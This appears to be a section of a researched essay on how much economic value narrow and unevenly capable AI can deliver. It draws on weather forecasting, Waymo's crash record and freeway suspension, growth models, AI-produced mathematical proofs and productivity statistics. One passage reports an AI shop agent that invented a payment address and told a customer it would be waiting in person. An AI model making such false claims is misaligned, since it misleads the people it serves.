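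The team tested AI models on the date that matters for planting, rather than simply choosing the one with the best average score. It then blended them with a statistical model of what farmers would already expect from past seasons. The blend was more accurate at long range than any of its components. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that the forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's advance that year. Such pauses catch out farmers who plant at the first rain.

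The number of farmers reached is a poor measure of how much they gained, since some will have ignored the message and others had no better option than their usual date. If, for illustration, a quarter of them acted on the forecast and gained $50 each, the total would be $475 million in a season. That would be an excellent return on inexpensive software, but an extra percentage point of world growth in a single year is worth about $1 trillion, roughly 2,000 times as much.

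Better forecasts also help power companies, shipping lines and people in the path of a storm. But even a perfect forecast can save at most what people lose by being unprepared for the weather, so weather forecasting is unlikely to be transformative by itself.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars have Level 4 automation, meaning they can drive without supervision under certain conditions. No car yet has Level 5 automation, which would let it drive anywhere in any conditions.

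Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how the human benchmark combines police crash records with state estimates of miles driven, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo weights this benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hits something or is hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked.

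The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, published a more independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police.

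| Analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Reportable to police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 81% fewer |

The two analyses agree closely on injuries, although the IIHS study relies on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Waymo's 82% includes an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS found more variation between cities in police-reportable crashes, with 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

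Other limits matter more. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful driver. None of the cities in the two analyses gets much snow. The company's cars have not driven enough miles to produce a separate result for deaths. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that the software also keeps changing, so a record from several years may not describe the cars on the road today.

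There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries where they operate, although the safety comparison leaves out freeways. The total benefit is small so far because the cars operate in few places. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 come to less than 0.01% of that.

### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused freeway trips nationwide in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. It then recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update, following more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Freeway trips resumed gradually from late July.

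The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere the same day. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

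Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars. One was issued because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that the company had no final remedy. The other was issued because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

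### Do unusual situations need general competence?

A human driver can work out what an odd arrangement of cones or a police officer's gesture means by knowing what road crews and police do and why. If driverless cars need this kind of understanding, each software update will fix some arrangements of cones but not others. The failure of the summer's update is some evidence that they do.

It is weak evidence, though. Construction zones are common, so Waymo can collect many examples, and its cars had been carrying passengers on freeways for only a year. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake. We cannot tell from 11 entries whether the cars do worse than people without knowing how many closures they passed correctly.

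Remote help solves part of the problem. Waymo's cars can contact a human agent when they need help interpreting a scene, and Reimer says of the service that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". But a car has to detect that it needs help before it can request it. If it misidentifies a closed lane as open, it may keep driving, and at freeway speed there is little time for anyone to correct the error.

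Restricting the routes is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the car's judgement. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, and that its service on city streets continued after the suspension. Passengers lose time on longer trips, but most of the service remains. A useful driverless taxi therefore doesn't need human general competence. The car that could replace most human driving is one that can drive anywhere, and it is still unknown whether that requires human general competence.

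### Where narrow systems work well

Weather forecasting and driving both provide plentiful data and a clear measure of success. Forecasters can compare each forecast with the weather that follows, and safety researchers can count injuries per mile. Choosing drug targets lacks such quick feedback. Even in weather and driving, the measures are less reliable for rare events. ECMWF's analyses and ERA5 often differ on whether a local temperature record was broken, and IIHS warns that federal crash reporting isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

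Both systems also depend on people and institutions to handle exceptions. National weather services already employed meteorologists who compare several models and decide when to issue a warning, so they could add an AI model even if it was sometimes wrong. Waymo had to set up its own remote support and needs a regulator's permission for the roads it uses. This difference helps explain why AI forecasts spread across the world within a few years while driverless taxis are still expanding city by city.

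The share of the economy that meets these conditions is hard to estimate from job or industry statistics, because a job usually includes some tasks that meet them and others that don't. An Indian farmer can get a good monsoon forecast from a narrow system. But the farmer also has to settle a dispute over water, find workers for the harvest and decide whether to borrow money for seed, and there is no archive of 58,000 examples from which a system could learn those tasks.

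## How much growth can come from automating only some tasks?

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth also analyze tasks rather than whole jobs. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do and how much cheaper it would make that work. Predicting what happens to the tasks AI can't do is harder, and those tasks may limit the gain from automating the others.

### Share of tasks times cost saving

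Economists often use Hulten's theorem to estimate how small improvements affect total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Under the theorem, when part of a competitive economy becomes more efficient, TFP rises by about that part's share of the economy times the cost saving. If AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by a fifth, TFP rises by about 1%.

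The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024. His calculation for the United States had four steps.

1. AI could help with or take over tasks worth about 20% of GDP.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of GDP.
3. In the experiments then available, AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost would fall by about 14.4%.
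4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI. The calculation is now mainly of historical interest, since the experiments used models from 2023 or earlier.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a figure about 16 times as large. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimated how long each task took the user with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. The average time saving was about 80%. Anthropic weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by their occupation's share of all US wages, and assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. It estimated that if the whole economy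 adopted the AI of 2025 over ten years, US labour productivity (output per hour of work) would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP about 1.1 points faster.

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | About 11% (implied) |
| Saving on each task | 27% of labour cost | 80% of time, entered as 1.61 |
| Labour's share of costs | A little over 0.5 | 0.6 |
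| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | About 11% |

The 11% is the share of work that would produce Anthropic's result if every affected task had the average saving. Anthropic doesn't state this figure itself. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the saving per task, which Anthropic enters as a natural logarithm. Someone who needs a fifth of the time can do five times as much, so the saving is entered as the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.61.

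Claude's estimate of its own usefulness is the weakest input. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and they correlated with the real times nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did (0.44 against 0.50). This supports Claude's estimates of how long work takes without AI, but it doesn't confirm the 80% saving.

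Controlled trials have usually found smaller gains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in experiments at real workplaces. If the workplace figures replace Claude's and the share of work stays at 11%, Anthropic's method would give only 0.16–0.29 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. The experiments predate the models of late 2026, so the figure for current models is probably higher.

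Anthropic has since lowered its own estimate of 1.8 points. The figure falls to 1.0–1.2 after accounting for how often Claude fails at a task, and falls further after accounting for tasks that AI can't speed up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation in 2024 with different inputs and got 0.68–1.3 points a year, according to the survey of estimates in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

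A gain of about one percentage point a year falls well short of doubling output within 20 years, but so did the gain from the steam engine. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts steam's contribution to productivity growth in the mid-19th century at 0.2% a year for 20 years and then 0.38% a year for another 20, or about 12% over the 40 years. Anthropic's revised estimate would produce roughly the same gain in ten years.

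### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when the cost of a task falls to almost nothing. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like that decision weak links. His best-known illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) retells it.

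In 2019 Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI and argued that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The key number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, scarce tasks hold back total output.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple, because output is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, so 1 divided by output equals the average of 1 divided by each amount. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one worker producing one unit of each. Output is 1. AI then does five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. For those five, 1 divided by the amount is zero, so the average falls to 0.5 and output doubles. If the five displaced workers move to the other five tasks, each of those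 has two workers and produces two units. The average falls to 0.25 and output reaches 4.

More generally, if a share s of the tasks becomes free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s) if workers stay at their current tasks and 1/(1−s)² if they move to the remaining ones. Automating 90% of the tasks would therefore multiply output by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the formulas for any elasticity σ. The result is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ) if nothing else changes, or to the power 1/(1−σ) if labour concentrates on the remaining tasks, so it depends heavily on σ.

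| Elasticity | Half automated, workers stay | Half automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1, an unlimited supply of even one task would make output infinite, which is a good reason to think the true figure is lower. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly estimate values from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits because companies can also respond to a change in prices by automating more tasks.

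The history of computers supports a low elasticity of substitution. Chips have 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it. AI may be more flexible than earlier machines, especially if it helps companies redesign their work to avoid slow steps. An elasticity between 0.3 and 0.5 seems reasonable for now.

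### A one-off rise, and how long it takes

The factors in the table are one-time increases in the level of output. Once AI has taken over its share of the tasks and workers have moved to the remaining ones, automation stops raising output. Growth then depends on how fast people improve at those remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

A one-off increase in output can still be transformative if it comes within about 20 years. Doubling output over 40 years would add only about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, roughly Anthropic's original estimate.

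The ten-task example leaves out capital. People who move to the remaining tasks need buildings, vehicles and tools, and society has to build more of these as output grows. Jones and Tonetti give a more realistic case in which AI makes all cognitive work free and unlimited. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP. Another third goes to other labour and the rest to capital. They calculate only what happens if no workers move to other tasks, but the same model can be extended beyond that case.

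| Stage | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all cognitive work and nobody moves | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Displaced workers move to the other labour | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Capital grows in line with output | 2.7 times | 4 times |

The later stages would be slow. In the second stage, half the workforce has to become as good at nursing, building and repair as the people who already do those jobs. In the last, the economy needs up to four times as much capital, which could take decades of investment even if land and energy didn't run short. The model also treats automated work as free. If half the tasks in the ten-task economy became ten times as productive, rather than infinitely productive, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level instead of 4 times, even with workers free to move.

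### Better machines or more tasks?

In a model with weak links, being extremely good at a task is worth little more than being very good at it. This limits the value of narrow AI, because much of the hope for it rests on superhuman performance at one task. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that an unlimited supply of everything software does would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3.

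Jones and Tonetti also looked for this pattern in the past. In every industry studied, machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. The pair calculated that if machines had kept improving at this rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the US private economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023.

This is striking evidence for the value of breadth, but the 87% isn't very secure. An elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would lower it to 57%. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to research the history of each industry and find out which tasks had been automated in each year. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people almost disappears.

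Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation produces new ideas, which in turn allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because automation will reach more tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Inference Magazine's model of partly automated cognitive work falls in between, adding 3–9% a year to growth, probably towards the lower end. Three extra percentage points a year would nearly double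 output in 20 years.

### Would automating research be worth more?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will bring more benefit by automating ordinary work than by advancing science. The heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, instead expect much of the benefit to come through science.

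US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Privately funded research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research contributed about the same, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more capital to work with. The rest came from factors such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D.

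They think a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which could be transformative by itself. But they doubt that AI could do all of a researcher's job before it could do most other jobs.

To show why, they went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do six of them, such as writing articles and grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing a long study. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and the mix was similar.

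These rough judgements treat each task as either automated or not, so they omit the value of a model that does most of a task and leaves the rest to a person. They also date from early 2025. Erdil and Barnett listed operating ordinary software among the missing abilities, and GPT-6 Astra can now do a good deal of it, but laboratory work is still a serious obstacle.

### What the growth accounts leave out

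Growth accounting probably understates the value of research. Companies buy more machines partly because somebody has invented better ones, so some of the growth credited to capital depends on research. Anthropic assumes in its calculation that investment follows TFP in this way. On that assumption, the 0.4 points from research would support about 0.67 points of labour productivity growth, or a third of the total rather than a fifth. Some of the growth attributed to the spread of known methods also depends on research done earlier in another company or country.

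Erdil and Barnett answer that even if research caused all TFP growth, a 1% increase in R&D would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour. That is still much more than their main estimate implies. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a related complaint, that Acemoglu set aside AI's effect on research. It argues that deep learning could double productivity growth just by making research rely more on computing and less on labour.

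GDP misses most of the value of better health, so medical research could be a small part of growth and a large part of AI's benefit. But automating research might not produce cures quickly, because medicines also need trials, factories and clinics, and much of that work is the ordinary kind Erdil and Barnett have in mind.

AI that speeds up AI research is the most important possible exception to Erdil and Barnett's argument. Better AI could find better algorithms, which would improve AI again without any new chips. They think this loop might have roughly even odds of sustaining itself if research needed only researchers' effort. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and they expect a shortage of it to stop the acceleration early. Inference Magazine also describes computing power as the main limit. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that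 ten times as much computing power would make the programme about five times faster.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is more optimistic. It estimates about a 50% chance that better software would sustain the acceleration alone, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are subjective judgements, and the more likely routes need factories and machinery as well as algorithms.

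*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loop mathematically. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth accelerates without limit. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

That result seems to show that very little automation outside software is enough, but only under two demanding conditions. AI must do all of software research, including long projects and choosing what to work on. Automation must also keep spreading to other tasks, or bottlenecks will stop it. An AI that met both conditions might begin below human general competence, but it probably wouldn't stay there. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how quickly partial automation could become full automation than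 of what partial automation is worth.

### How much of the economy would AI have to take over?

The ten-task model also gives the share of tasks that AI would have to make free and unlimited to double output. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share is 50% if workers stay in their current tasks and 29% if they move to the remaining tasks. At 0.3, the shares are 80% and 38%, respectively.

Narrow systems are far from covering these shares. To cover a third of the economy, they would have to do many kinds of work that lack the data and clear measures of success that weather forecasting and driving have. A narrow system can have a larger effect if it speeds up research. But research has bottlenecks too, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes in summarising work by Benjamin Jones. AlphaFold removed one slow step in biology, but drug developers still have to wait for clinical trials.

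Uneven general models have a much better chance because one model can work across many occupations. Suppose they took over half of cognitive work, which is a sixth of GDP, and made it free. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 20% at once, by about 40% after workers moved, and by nearly 80% after capital caught up. Output would still be a little short of doubling after decades of adjustment. At an elasticity of 0.3, the final gain would be about 50%.

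In the model, automating the second half of cognitive work would add more value than automating the first, because each remaining weak link limits everything else. Automating half of cognitive work yields only 25–30% of the gain from automating all of it, and capturing half of that gain would require automating about 70–75%. The model therefore supports the weak form of the claim, that most of the value requires very broad ability, but not the strong form.

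Even an AI that could do all cognitive work would leave physical tasks as bottlenecks until someone built capable robots. Fully automating both kinds of work changes the growth rate itself, because machines can then build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find across a range of models that automating production would greatly increase growth even without automating research. Over a long enough period, any one-off gain from partial automation would be small compared with the gain from faster growth.

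However, the period could be very long. Jones and Tonetti compared an economy that eventually automates everything, in which growth explodes, with one in which people must always do a small share of the tasks and growth eventually falls to a low rate. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, the two economies are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

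## What have general but uneven models delivered so far?

By late 2026 general models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but economists could barely detect AI's effect in US productivity statistics. The possible reasons for this gap have very different implications for how much more value people could get from models no better than today's.

### The mathematical results

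Most of the major results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that such a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with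 several proof checkers. Alpöge gave the search a good deal of direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, presented in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. The models found it on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. People could hardly have written the Lean version that quickly, so the models probably did most of the work on that step, at least.

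The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed the least direction. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves up to three variables. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case running time of any 3-SAT algorithm must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and an internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm with no human input. OpenAI released a separate refutation in October.

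The company Axiom Math used AI to check mathematicians' existing proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to turn the whole argument into a computer-checked proof. The work exposed errors in the published version, most of them minor.

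How much people contributed isn't always clear, since Lean can establish that a proof is valid but not who had the ideas. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown the Navier–Stokes equations, which mathematicians use to study fluid motion, to be "fatally flawed". Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and says OpenAI denied all the allegations.

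Results without a Lean proof need more caution. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many of the proofs. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Is a solved problem the same as understanding?

In September 2026, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems. It argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' race to solve them harms mathematics.

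The Riemann proof is a good example of this complaint. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading 50 pages every working day, a person would need about 20 years to finish it.

An AI proof can be the start of human understanding, though in these cases people had to do the further work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations within days of the first.

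Even a proof nobody understands has some value. Number theorists have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis undermined many results about how hard other problems are, because they had assumed it.

These achievements show that AI can do important intellectual work without human general competence. They don't yet meet the standard for transformative gains in knowledge, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of discovery across many sciences for 20 years. They span a few months in one field, where answers can be checked without a laboratory, patients or customers.

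### Why the same agents succeed at some research and fail at other research

Researchers often call this kind of ability "jagged". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the word to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. Toner's example is an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It invented a payment address, sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

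That was an earlier model, but the unevenness persists in work that AI companies know well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention.

| Research task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
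|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement since March may come partly from better choices about what to delegate. The overall rates also apply only to delegated tasks, so they don't imply that agents could do 46% of all research work.

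Task length explains some of the unevenness, but probably not most of it. If agents had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, agents that finished 46% of three-hour tasks would finish only about 21% of six-hour tasks (0.46 × 0.46). The actual figure for the longer tasks was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but the actual figure was 13%. A likely reason is that agents handle some kinds of work well at almost any length and fail at other kinds from the start, although researchers may also be choosier about the long tasks they delegate.

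The difference between 79% and 25% fits that explanation. An agent that monitors a training run looks for signs of trouble that engineers have seen many times. Code that serves a model has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, so it can go wrong in more ways. This is an inference from the tasks themselves, since success rates don't explain why the agents failed.

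Agents seem to be weakest at deciding what to do. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, complained about "AI slop", and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports, citing OpenAI's September figures, that high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did. This may be changing, because the researchers also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

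### What a 46% success rate is worth

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time if its work is quick to check. A researcher might give an agent a three-hour task, check the result, and do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. On average, the share of time saved is the agent's success rate minus the share of the three hours spent on instructions and checking.

| Success rate | Saving if instructions and checks take 20 minutes | Saving if they take an hour |
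|---|---|---|
| 79% | 68% | 46% |
| 46% | 35% | 13% |
| 25% | 14% | −8% |

If checking its work takes an hour, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time is worse than no agent. This helps explain why general models have done so much in mathematics, where Lean makes checking almost effortless, and less in work where an expert has to read everything.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth using. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output, but the enthusiasm comes from people who build AI for a living and deal with its failures every day.

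### The economic record

So far AI has affected the US economy mostly because companies are spending so much to build it. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used a Federal Reserve model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but he estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't count towards GDP. Including the extra consumer spending from higher share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6%.

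These figures measure demand. Spending on data centres raises a country's GDP that year even if nobody ever uses them, so the 0.6% is not evidence that AI is useful. Furman left productivity effects out of the simulation and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports Furman's view in July that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, attributes none of the US productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 to an "AI miracle" and calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026.

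Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are closer to Furman's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appear small so far, though there are some signs that it has affected people early in their careers. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

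Surveys suggest that many people have tried AI but few companies rely on it. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not increased.

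GDP also leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, but each user's gain would have to be large for the total to be significant relative to GDP. If 100 million Americans each gained $20 a month beyond what they paid, the total would be $24 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. For the total to reach 1% of GDP, each would have to gain about $280 a month.

### Slow adoption

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two records is that most people hardly use the models. Furman divides companies into three groups. Most haven't adopted AI on any scale. Some are less productive for now because they have hired staff to work out how to use it but have gained little so far. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity dips before it rises.

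A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose AI helps the 16% of employees who use it daily with a quarter of their work, and makes that work 20% more productive, which is within the range found in workplace experiments. National output per worker would rise by about 0.8% (0.16 × 0.25 × 0.20). Furman's half a point is close to that, so the small economic effect is roughly what we should expect from so little use.

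Slow adoption alone doesn't explain McKinsey's flat 37% so well, because more companies should be reporting an effect on profit as use spreads. Profit is an imperfect measure, though, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers.

### Bottlenecks and missing abilities

Slow adoption can't explain the results at AI companies, which use agents more than anyone. If every agent workday at OpenAI produced as much as a researcher's workday, each researcher would now be getting nearly seven times as much done. The best outside estimate, which the evaluator METR made for Anthropic, puts progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. That difference is too large to ignore, even though the companies differ and hours of running time are a poor measure of useful work.

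Bottlenecks, such as waiting for chips to run an experiment or for someone to judge the result, could account for part of it. eWeek reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power then, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from agents. Radiology may be another example. Mihov notes that AI can now read X-rays and other scans, yet hospitals want more radiologists than before, because each can get through more images with AI's help.

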